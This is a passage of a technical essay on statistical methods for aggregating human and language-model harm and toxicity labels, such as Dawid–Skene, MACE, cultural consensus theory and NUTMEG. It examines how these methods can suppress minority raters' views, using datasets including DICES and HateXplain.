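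The larger group doesn't always determine the true label. Suppose twelve raters share one standard but apply it correctly only 65% of the time, while three others share a different standard and apply it correctly 95% of the time. The groups again hold opposite views on 20% of items. On a typical contested item, the twelve split eight to four and the three side with the four, so majority voting returns the larger group's label, eight to seven.

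A reliability model can reverse this vote even if it starts with the larger group's standard as the truth on every item. Each of the twelve then has an accuracy of 65% and a weight of 0.62, and each of the three has an accuracy of 77% and a weight of 1.21, so the smaller group's label wins by 6.10 to 4.95. Once the model treats the smaller group's standard as the truth on contested items, the three appear 95% accurate and the twelve only 59%, and the margin on the same item grows to 10.29 to 2.91.

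A small group can determine the latent true label in this way when its members are much more consistent than everyone else. If the twelve had also applied their standard correctly 95% of the time, their votes would have easily outweighed those of the three. In practice, the consistent group might be colleagues who trained together, or several copies of one language model among distracted human raters. If two groups are equally large and equally consistent, both standards fit the votes equally well, and chance differences in the starting labels may determine which standard the final labels follow.

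The same mechanism lets Dawid–Skene find a few experts in a crowd of guessers, as in Gao and Zhou's constructed example. But three experts can produce the same votes as three people who share an unusual standard, so the model's success with the experts is no reason to trust its results with the other group.

### Adding item difficulty

Models such as GLAD relax the assumption of constant error rates by adding a difficulty for each item. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, propose a more general model for two labels. Each rater has one ability for harmful items and another for safe ones, which correspond to sensitivity and specificity. If α is the relevant ability, the probability of a correct answer is:

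λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(−δ(α − β)))

Here β is the item's difficulty, and raising it lowers every annotator's accuracy. The item's discrimination, δ, determines how much an annotator's ability affects accuracy. The last number, λ, is the chance of getting the item right by guessing, so accuracy can't fall below it. Dawid–Skene is the special case in which every item has β = 0, δ = 1 and λ = 0.

Han and colleagues fitted several versions to the dentists' X-ray judgments and to textual entailment labels from Mechanical Turk. On both datasets, the version with difficulty and discrimination but no guessing best predicted ratings left out of the fit. Dawid–Skene predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes. Assuming that all items are equally difficult therefore works poorly even for questions that have a right answer.

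A difficulty parameter works well for a technical item that careful raters often get wrong, because the model can attribute their mistakes to the item. A contested item isn't hard in this sense, because everyone in the invented pool can apply their own standard to it as easily as to any other item. With only one true label per item, the model can explain the split vote in two ways.

The model can treat a contested item as one on which raters are nearly guessing. If each rater has a 60% chance of being right, a vote has a weight of only 0.41, and a three-to-two split leaves the winning label with a probability of 60%. This penalizes no rater much for disagreeing, and the low probability is a useful warning. But the explanation is wrong, because if raters were nearly guessing, 48% of them would change their answers if they judged the item again. In the invented pool, only about 10% would, because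 each rater has a settled view and departs from it only by mistake.

The model can also treat a contested item as a hard question that only able raters get right, and the smaller group as less able. This fits the votes better when there are many labels per rater, since the same people repeatedly vote together. Suppose the larger group makes up 70% of the pool, its view is the truth, and the model has a difficulty for each item but no discrimination or guessing. The best-fitting model then estimates the smaller group's accuracy on uncontested items at 87%. This is closer to the real 95% than the 77% estimated with a single error rate, but the model still attributes some of the disagreement to lower ability in the smaller group. It estimates that group's accuracy on contested items at 36%, so a vote from the group for a label slightly lowers that label's estimated probability.

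Han and colleagues also exclude raters who do worse than chance, whom they consider unrealistic in ordinary crowdsourcing. This prevents the model from swapping the labels. But a careful group that disagreed with the consensus on more than half the items would also score below chance, and a dataset of mostly borderline cases could contain such a group. The model would have to treat its members as little better than spammers.

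### Panels of language models

Projects increasingly use several language models as raters, and their errors cluster too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent raters, where k is the number of models and r the average correlation:

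k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

A majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% for independent raters with the same error rates. Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7%, and weighting votes by accuracy, as estimated from the answer key, reached only 72.2%. On three other datasets, Dawid–Skene and majority voting came within a percentage point of each other. Item difficulty explains little of the shortfall from 94%. When Kohli let the models' error rates vary with how much the 100 people had disagreed, this accounted for 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer categories.

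These "errors" are departures from a human majority, however, and Kohli acknowledges that on the most divisive items the majority label may be a preference where no correct answer exists. The models also tended to depart in the same direction. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the confusions came from answering "contradiction" too readily. Nine people with a low threshold for calling something harmful would produce the same pattern of votes.

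Using better models from different companies may not help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with a known preferred answer. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote matched the reference label on 68% of pairs, slightly below the models' average accuracy of 71%.

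Hossain and colleagues caution that the equivalent number of raters doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. They also found that the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable, if only a few of the models share errors. The smaller group in the invented pool would be just as easy to overlook, since the correlation is 0.73 inside the group but 0.07 across the pool.

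Language models often disagree about harm even though their errors are correlated. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), models often disagreed about the same output, and they were less reliable on topics such as financial advice than on overt violence. Even Kohli's nine models were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items. A panel of models can therefore look diverse even when its members share many mistakes. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models as raters at all when human experts disagree for substantive reasons.

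Another approach is to model the dependence between raters directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of models that makes them more or less likely to vote the same way. They construct an example with three models, two of which nearly always agree. When those two disagree, a calculation that uses each model's correct error rates but assumes independence gives one label a probability of 97%, when the correct probability is 4%. The example is artificial, since two of its three models are usually wrong and this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. But they also prove that even when every model is better than chance, ignoring dependence can leave a share of errors that persists however many models vote.

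Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method on real toxicity labels that six language models gave to 4,000 online comments. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters had called it toxic. The method had an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a weighted vote that assumes independence and 0.69 for a majority vote. They sampled comments evenly across levels of human support for the toxic label, so on about half of the comments, between a quarter and three quarters of the raters had chosen "toxic". The method therefore better predicted what most human raters said, including on many comments where a large minority disagreed.

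## What happens when these methods are run on harm labels

Every rater in the invented pool was careful by assumption, but real harm datasets seldom record which raters were careful. DICES-350, the smaller of the two DICES datasets, is an exception. Its organisers assessed each rater and kept the answers of the 19 they rejected, so researchers can test whether a method such as MACE identifies the same raters.

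### Who rated the DICES conversations

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the US to judge all 350 conversations, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups (three age bands crossed with four racial or ethnic groups). A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label was stricter than the crowd's majority on 30% of the conversations and more lenient on 4%. A reliability model fitted to the crowd's votes is unlikely to close this gap, because it would treat a lenient standard that most raters share as the accurate one.

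The 19 rejections depended partly on the labels themselves. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that the organisers looked for raters with suspicious timing, repeated answers or unusually frequent disagreement with others. They then inspected each suspect's answers by hand and removed those who failed. Some of the 19 may therefore be sincere people with uncommon views.

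The organisers also rejected raters unevenly across demographic groups. Comparing the original 123 raters with the remaining 104 shows that they rejected 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. They rejected 8 of 36 Millennials and none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers are small, but they show that deciding who counts as careless can also change the panel's demographic balance.

### Differences between groups of raters

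In one DICES conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 remaining raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

The majority label from the whole pool therefore matches the view of most of the Black raters here, but not that of most of the White raters. Few projects, however, have 104 raters per item. If five raters were drawn at random from a population that split the way the White raters did, a majority of the five would call the conversation unsafe 25% of the time. The figure would be 84% for a population that split like the Black raters, and about two thirds for one that split like the whole pool.

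A gap this large is not typical of the dataset. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) report that the earlier analysis found no substantial differences by race or gender alone, but did find differences between groups defined by both. Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters from both DICES datasets and found that the combined effects of race and gender were especially strong among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters also responded particularly strongly to how harmful a conversation was, though only ten raters identified as Indigenous.

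Prabhakaran and colleagues measure such differences by dividing the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that members share a view that outsiders don't. They then shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often a random group scores as high as the real one. This avoids treating one person's 350 answers as 350 independent observations, as simpler tests would.

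Which racial group of raters agrees most can depend on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with one another most on a measure that corrects for chance, but White raters agreed most by the average share of a group choosing its most popular answer. These differences could affect a reliability model, since it gives more weight to people who agree consistently, whatever standard they agree on.

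### Ranking raters and removing the lowest

Fleisig and colleagues used DICES-350 to test three ways of scoring raters, including MACE's estimate of competence and each rater's average Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) with every other rater.

The third score came from CrowdTruth, a set of quality measures designed for ambiguous items. It multiplies two kinds of agreement:

rater quality = (agreement with each other rater) × (agreement with the others' combined answers)

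Both parts give less weight to items on which many people disagree, so a dissenting answer lowers a rater's score less on an ambiguous item. The first part also gives more weight to agreement with high-quality raters. Since each rater's score depends on the other raters' scores, the method recalculates them until they stabilize.

For each score, Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked raters, a few at a time, and checked how well this separated the 19 rejected raters from the other 104. They did the same with a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences of crowdwork. The survey had 16 questions with a seven-point scale, and its organisers had marked 40 respondents as spammers.

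Of the 123 DICES raters, 19 were spammers, so removing nobody classifies the other 104 (85%) correctly. MACE and kappa improved on this slightly, and did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, or two to five people. Even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 would remain. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as more raters were removed. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody at any point.

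Removing a rater adds one correct classification if the rater is a spammer and subtracts one if not, so removal is better than doing nothing only if more than half of those removed are spammers. MACE and kappa lost their advantage over doing nothing once they had removed about 10% of the DICES raters, so from then on at least half of the people they had removed were ones the organisers had kept. On the survey, this was true at every cut-off.

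The test should have favoured the filters, at least on DICES, because the organisers had looked for frequent disagreement and repeated answers, which the filters can also detect. Yet most of the rejected raters looked ordinary. The few who stood out gave uniform answers, but this is partly because the organisers had looked for repeated answers when choosing whom to reject.

### What removal does to the remaining labels

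Fleisig and colleagues also measured how much disagreement remained after filtering. They averaged the entropy of the labels across items, which is higher when raters split more evenly. Average entropy generally fell as the filters removed more people, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth. Removing people at random didn't have this effect, so the drop came from which people the filters removed.

Lower entropy could be an improvement if the lost disagreement was spam. To check this, the researchers compared the average label on each item after filtering with the average among raters the organisers had kept. If 40% of genuine raters call a conversation unsafe and the share falls to 33% after filtering, the filter has moved the result by 7 percentage points, even if the majority label is still "safe".

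This error eventually grew with every method as more raters were removed. On the survey, it changed little until about 5% of raters had been removed. On DICES, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other filters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters if a project relies on labels alone. They also suggest using other evidence, such as time spent on the task or answers to test questions that have unambiguous answers.

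Leaving some spammers in may do less damage than one would expect. If 15% of raters are spammers, as in DICES, a random panel of three includes at least one about 40% of the time but two or more only 6% of the time. A single spammer can't outvote two attentive raters who agree, but does decide the label when those two disagree, as they often will on contested items.

### Why MACE can catch someone who always answers "safe"

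Fleisig and colleagues then replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. Some answered at random, while others always gave the most common answer in the dataset. The results for all the tests were:

| Spammers | MACE | Average kappa | CrowdTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, DICES | slightly better than removing nobody | slightly better | worse |
| Real, survey | no better | no better | no better |
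| Simulated, random answers | clearly better | clearly better | clearly better |
| Simulated, fixed answer, DICES | perfect | no better | no better |
| Simulated, fixed answer, survey | no better | no better | no better |

Simple agreement is a poor way to detect raters who give every conversation the same label, because that label is often the one most other raters chose. Suppose 20% of conversations are harmful by consensus. Someone who always clicks "safe" matches the consensus 80% of the time, while the cautious rater from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, matches it only 75% of the time. A filter that ranks people by agreement would therefore remove the cautious rater before the one who always clicks "safe".

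MACE instead ranks the cautious rater above the one who always says "safe". Competence in MACE is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which measures how much a rater's answers change with the true label. The rater who always says "safe" has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so their competence is 0. The cautious rater's is 0.65.

This works only if the true labels vary. On most of the survey questions, the most common answer was the same point on the scale. MACE inferred that this point was usually the "true" answer, so a respondent who always chose it looked almost perfectly competent. Something similar could happen in a harm dataset where nearly every item is safe.

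Kappa's failure on the DICES simulation is harder to explain. Fleisig and colleagues attribute it to the high agreement that a fixed answer achieves. That explanation fits CrowdTruth, but kappa corrects for chance, and the correction cancels all of the agreement for a rater who never varies their answer. Such a rater's kappa with anyone who does vary is exactly 0, while the cautious rater's kappa with the consensus would be 0.45. For two raters who both always answer "safe", kappa is zero divided by zero. The simulation contained many such pairs, so the result may depend on how the software handled undefined values. Kappa did about as well as MACE on the real DICES spammers, so the evidence that MACE is the better filter comes mostly from the simulation.

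### Removing raters and weighting them

Fleisig and colleagues tested MACE as a filter, although its designers built it mainly to estimate labels. When MACE estimates labels, it keeps every annotator. The person who always clicks "safe" has no effect on the result. A dissenter with a competence of 0.54 loses weight, for the reasons given in the previous section, but can still change a close vote. The filtering results therefore show that competence is a poor way to tell dissenters from spammers, but they don't show how many of MACE's final labels would be wrong.

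There is also little data. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but could use only these two. The others were often unusable because nobody had identified the spammers or because the spammers' answers were no longer available. In both usable datasets, every rater answered every question. Most harm datasets have much less overlap between raters, so any of these scores would be based on less evidence.

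### Looking for each group's rules

If a dissenter isn't a spammer, a project may want to know what rule they are applying. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to recover such rules from the labels. They use language models to list concepts that might matter for safety and record which appear in each conversation. The concepts include chatbot behaviors such as changing the subject or asking a follow-up question. An algorithm then looks for combinations of concepts that predict a rater's "unsafe" labels. A conversation counts as safe if it contains none of these combinations.

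The method reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels that five language models gave in two other safety datasets. In a test with a known answer, one language model labeled the data twice, once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once with instructions to treat drugs as safe, and the rules the method recovered differed as expected.

The method found both misunderstandings and disputable readings of the task among individual DICES raters. Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge the chatbot's last response. Clearer instructions might fix this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these examples safe, but the guidelines left room for either view. A reliability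 model would lower the weight of both groups in the same way.

Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups by taking the majority label within each one and looking for rules that predicted it. In one conversation, the user claims the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. The rules for Millennials classed this as unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot appears to recommend tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled that unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

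Oesterling and colleagues then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority label of all raters. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A classifier trained on the majority labels would not learn these objections. Overlooked objections that a group's own rules could explain made up a smaller share for women, White raters, Generation Z and people with a college degree, which were the largest groups in their categories. The paper plots the number of lost "unsafe" labels for each group but doesn't state the numbers in the text.

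These group rules may be unreliable for several reasons. The study describes using all 123 raters and doesn't mention excluding the 19 whom the organisers had rejected, so 8 of the 36 raters used for the Millennial label may have been careless. A rule can also rest on very few examples, because there are only 350 conversations and many possible combinations of concepts. The researchers check the rules by measuring what share of a group's distinctive "unsafe" labels its own rules explain, but a rule that flagged nearly everything would also score well on that measure.

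The comparison also leaves out some of the disagreement that a majority vote discards. Each group's label is itself a majority vote, which hides dissent within the group. Since the rules can only move a conversation's label toward unsafe, they can't represent a group that thinks the majority is too quick to object.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a classifier also covers those groups' objections. This resembles flagging an item if any rater objects, but with groups in place of individuals, and it has the same trade-off.

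### Where hate speech raters disagree

HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" by three crowdworkers. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. Majority voting discards at least one of the three labels on each of those posts, or about one in six of all the labels collected.

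Much of the disagreement is over how harmful a post is. In the test set, 43% of the disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. These disputes would disappear if the project needed to know only whether a post was harmful. The raters would still be split on more than a quarter of all test posts, where at least one chose "normal" and at least one did not.

HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that led to their decision. For pairs of raters who had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. This overlap was at least 0.3 for 73% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, it was about as high as for pairs who had chosen the same label. This suggests that many of these raters had noticed the same thing but applied different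 thresholds for hate speech, although three labels per post are too few to rule out carelessness in any one case.

Dawid–Skene can represent a rater's high bar as a confusion between two particular labels, as it did for the Phrase Detectives player who mistook properties for new things. MACE would predict that a rater with a high bar also answers "offensive" too often on normal posts.

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier on the majority labels. It was right on 80% of the posts on which all three raters agreed and 58% of the others. When it was wrong about a post on the border between hate speech and offensive speech, its confidence averaged 71%. Training on the proportions of votes instead gave almost the same accuracy and reduced that confidence to 65%. These accuracies appear to be measured against the majority label, so a classifier that had learned the outvoted rater's view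 perfectly would score badly on the disputed posts. The comparison therefore can't show whether training on proportions preserves minority views.

### How many labels would change

It is hard to find a study that applies majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE to the same human harm labels and counts how many labels change. None seems to be well known for AI-safety data, though one may exist. Researchers have had plenty of data to use. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists 48 that settle disagreements by majority vote.

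A reliability model would rarely overturn a unanimous vote, so the choice of method could affect roughly half of the posts in HateXplain at most. The actual share would probably be much smaller, because a model reverses a two-to-one vote only if it estimates that the outvoted rater is considerably more reliable than the other two.

In the toxicity experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues, which used language models as raters, the weighted vote that assumed independent errors was 72% accurate and the majority vote was 69% accurate. The two methods must therefore have disagreed on at least 3% of the comments. They may have disagreed on many more, because each comment that only the majority vote got right cancels out one that only the weighted vote got right.

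Sound recordings provide a stronger example. In *What is the ground truth?* (2021), several people marked which sounds they heard in each recording. Majority voting produced 73 "speech" labels, and MACE produced 148. Accepting the label whenever at least one person marked speech would have produced 273. MACE still produced 108 when the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence were left out. It also produced more labels than majority voting for every other type of sound.

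A likely reason is that people often fail to mark a sound that is there, so MACE learns to give less weight to some annotators' missing marks. But the even prior in the original version of MACE also makes it tend to find too many cases of anything rare. There is no answer key, so the extra labels could be sounds that the majority missed or false alarms.

DICES-350 would be well suited to the missing comparison. Its labels are public, and Aroyo and colleagues point out that it has enough labels per conversation for researchers to draw smaller samples of the usual size. Researchers could draw thousands of panels of three or five raters, apply each method, count how often the resulting labels differ, and check which groups' judgments the changed labels favour.

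## Models that allow more than one true label

A reliability model returns true labels and competence scores for any table of votes, even if the raters judge by different standards. The output doesn't show that the standards differ, so researchers who want to know have to separately test the assumption that each item has one true label.

### Agreement that one truth can't explain

If each item has one true label and raters err independently, their accuracies are enough to predict how often any two of them agree. A pair that agrees much more often than predicted must have something else in common.

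In the invented pool, a one-truth model estimates that the larger group is 95% accurate and the smaller group is 77% accurate. It predicts that two people from the smaller group will agree on 65% of items (0.77² + 0.23²), but they actually agree on just over 90%. Its predictions for all other pairs are exact. Pairs within the smaller group make up 9% of all pairs, so the average gap across the pool is about 2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. A root-mean-square average, like the one in *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, gives large gaps more weight and would be 8 points.

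The test needs pairs of raters who have labelled many of the same items. With 150 raters, 500 items and five labels per item, two raters share an average of 0.45 items. With so little overlap, analysts can't test individual pairs and can only pool pairs within groups they already know about.

Another approach is a posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate several hundred new datasets, and compares some feature of the real data with its simulated values. If the real value falls well outside the simulated range, the model does not capture that feature well.

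Dawid–Skene may fit poorly for reasons unrelated to raters' values. Han and colleagues examined the number of positive votes per item, which Dawid–Skene failed to reproduce. Adding item difficulty brought the simulated vote counts much closer to the real ones, even though the model still had one true label per item. Vote counts also don't record who cast each vote, so they can't show that the same people keep voting together. The pattern of agreement between raters is a better feature to check for this purpose.

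### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists often interview people about a culture without knowing the right answers or who knows them. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares this to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a method, now called cultural consensus theory, that includes a test of whether one answer key fits everyone.

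Their model resembles MACE. An informant knows the answer with probability D, the informant's cultural competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the L possible answers. Informants i and j then give the same answer at this rate:

match rate = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Rearranging gives a match rate corrected for guessing:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × match rate − 1)/(L − 1)

With two possible answers, the right-hand side is twice the match rate minus 1. This is the formula used earlier to recover three raters' accuracies from their agreement rates, with D equal to 2p − 1.

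Romney and colleagues apply factor analysis to a table of the corrected match rates, with a row and a column for each informant. A factor gives each informant a number, called a loading, and explains the agreement between two informants as the product of their loadings. If there is one truth, a single factor should explain everything except chance variation, and its loadings are the informants' competences. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it explains. The test for a single truth is therefore that the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and all the loadings on the first factor should be positive. Researchers now usually require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second.

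The method worked well on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, and the estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the answer key. The model recovered the right answer to 39 questions. It got the other one wrong because most of the students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton.

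A second dataset came from Guatemala, where 24 women sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, so the data passed easily. Yet 17 of the 24 women said that polio was not contagious, and the model presumably gave that as the answer, because the theory counts whatever the group believes as true. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) added language models to the respondents of an international values survey, and on some topics the language models scored higher on competence than the people. They similarly caution that a high score shows closeness to the majority's answers, not better knowledge of the culture.

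The women's answers about whether each disease needs a hot or a cold remedy failed the test. The first two factors explained 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other 12, whose answers didn't fit a single-factor model either. They concluded that the women had no coherent set of beliefs on the subject.

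A failed test can also mean that there are several sets of beliefs. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) reanalysed the answers with a method that groups people by how they answered. The method assigns people to groups at random, works out each group's most likely answers, moves each person to the group that fits best, and repeats. A score that penalises extra groups then determines how many to keep.

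Mueller and Veinott's method found two groups, which agreed on the remedies for 13 diseases and disagreed on 14. Among those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other group did the reverse. Both groups' choices correlated strongly with contagion (0.79 and −0.85). The opposite signs are less impressive than they look, because Mueller and Veinott had selected the diseases on which the groups disagreed, but that selection doesn't explain the strength of the correlations. However, the sample was small (23 people), and if they fell neatly into two groups, one might have expected the 12 informants with positive loadings to share a factor.

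### Why a split pool can pass the test

Many harm datasets would pass the three-to-one rule even if their raters were divided. If two groups are equally consistent and everyone labels a large number of items, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second depends only on the groups' sizes and the share of items they contest:

| Share of items contested | Groups split 50/50 | Split 70/30 | Split 80/20 |
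|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 23 | 31 |
| 10% | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |

The invented pool, split 70/30 with 20% of items contested, has a ratio of 5.3 and no negative loadings, so it passes both parts of the test. Its ratio is nearly the same as the one for the students' general knowledge. With an 80/20 split, the ratio never falls below 4, however much the groups disagree.

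Panels of language models show the same weakness in the rule. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) used four personas for each of 20 countries to answer 310 scenarios. Every panel passed the rule, with a median ratio above 20, although the personas split on about one scenario in ten on average and on nearly a third in one country. The rule can also mislead in the other direction. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) calls the rule a heuristic and reports that a one-truth model did well even on datasets that failed it.

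Reporting only the ratio can hide an even deeper split. Mueller and Veinott ran the test on 19 US Senate votes about union issues. The first factor explained 25 times as much as the second, but more than half of the senators had negative loadings because the two parties voted in opposite ways. Mueller and Veinott's own method, which did not use party membership, sorted the senators into four groups, two entirely Republican and two almost entirely Democratic.

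### Testing for several truths

*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) gives a more careful test. Its model puts each respondent in one of several groups, each with its own set of true answers. The correlation between two respondents is the product of three correlations: the first respondent's with their own group's true answers, the second respondent's with theirs, and the correlation between the two sets of true answers. In the invented pool, the equivalent numbers are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so the corrected match rate is 0.49 between people from different groups and 0.81 within a group.

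The number of large eigenvalues usually equals the number of groups, so the analyst looks at the whole series instead of just the ratio of the first to the second. With 100 raters from the invented pool and 350 items, the first two eigenvalues would be about 68 and 13, and the rest around 1 or less. The second is much smaller than the first but far too large to be due to chance.

Anders and colleagues turn this into a posterior predictive check. They fit the model with one group, then two, and so on, and simulate 500 datasets from each fit. They choose the smallest number of groups for which the simulated eigenvalues match the real ones. In a test with three simulated groups of 20 people and 30 items, the fits with one and two groups failed, the fit with three passed, and the model assigned everyone to the right group. They warn that an extra group may not show up if it is small or if its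 answers closely resemble another group's. Minorities in harm datasets may well meet both conditions. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) develops a similar model for ratings on an ordered scale.

The test can find a second factor even when every item has one true label, as in Gao and Zhou's example of medical and slang experts. When a medical expert and a slang expert judge the same item, one of them is always guessing, so the two groups agree with each other no more often than chance. The test would therefore find two factors, as it would for two groups with different values. Raters who share a misunderstanding of the guidelines could also produce an extra factor. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the items on which the groups disagree.

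### How NUTMEG works

Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG for use when each rater's group is already known. It works like MACE, except that each item has one true label per group, and a rater who makes an effort gives their own group's label.

Suppose five raters each have a competence of 0.9 and choose either label equally often when spamming. Three raters from the larger group label an item safe, and two from the smaller group label it harmful. If the model allows only one true label, the item has a 95% probability of being safe, and the two raters who labeled it harmful were almost certainly spamming. Under NUTMEG, the item is safe for the larger group and harmful for the smaller one, each with a probability above 99%, and probably none of the five raters were spamming.

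The published NUTMEG model gives each rater their own competence and habit, and draws each group's true labels independently of the other groups' labels. Fitting NUTMEG should therefore give the same estimates as running MACE separately on each group's labels, except on items that nobody from a group has labelled. When a group has no labels for an item, NUTMEG finds other items on which the remaining groups have the same estimated labels, and averages the group's probabilities over those items.

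Treating the groups as unrelated makes the model more likely to infer that they disagree. If the only smaller-group rater on an item labels it "harmful", the model puts the probability that "harmful" is that group's true label at 95%, even if everyone in the larger group said "safe". If the model assumed that the groups agree on 80% of items, the probability would be 83%. If it assumed 95% agreement, the probability would be only 50%, because a rating error would be as likely as a real difference between the groups.

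### What NUTMEG recovered

NUTMEG estimated competence better than MACE in the simulation described earlier, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.58. It recovered most of the smaller group's labels at every level of disagreement, and was about as accurate as the other methods for the larger group. As the average rate of spam rose from 0 to 25%, its accuracy for the smaller group fell by about 4%. It overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare, as expected from the calculation above, and underestimated it when disagreement was very common.

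Ivey and colleagues then varied the size of the smaller group, with 20% of items contested and a 10% spam rate. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the smaller group's labels when that group made up 30% of raters, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10%.

A rough calculation reproduces the 92%. With five random raters, 17% of items get no label from a group that makes up 30% of the pool. On those items, assuming that the group shares the larger group's view is right 80% of the time. On the others, a single label from the group is right about 95% of the time, since half of the random spam is correct by luck:

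0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.80 = 0.92

As a baseline, assigning the smaller group the larger group's label on every item is 80% accurate. If the smaller group makes up 10% of raters, five randomly chosen raters per item leave 59% of items without a label from the group, and 15 still leave 21%. Ensuring that at least one member labels each item would cost much less than adding raters at random, and Ivey and colleagues also advise focusing on coverage of each group.

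The simulation suits NUTMEG well because everyone in a group has the same opinion, the model is given each annotator's group, and spammers answer at random. Real spammers may instead give unusually uniform answers, as seen in the DICES data.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from POPQUORN, where people rated the politeness and offensiveness of texts from 1 to 5. They converted each rating to one of two labels and ran NUTMEG separately for groups defined by gender, age, race and education. They then trained classifiers with one output per group and measured how closely the predicted probabilities matched the labels of new raters from each group.

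Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better on politeness than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or individual raters' raw labels, but there was no significant difference on offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues found many ambiguous texts in the offensiveness data, such as encouraging messages with vulgar words. They suggest that the variation in those labels didn't correspond to differences between groups of raters.

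Even the politeness result doesn't show that NUTMEG's model of spam helps. The classifiers trained on majority votes and on MACE's labels gave one output for all groups, so they couldn't have predicted a difference between groups. A majority vote within each group would have been a closer comparison, because it also gives one label per group but doesn't estimate annotators' competence.

### Objections to fixed groups

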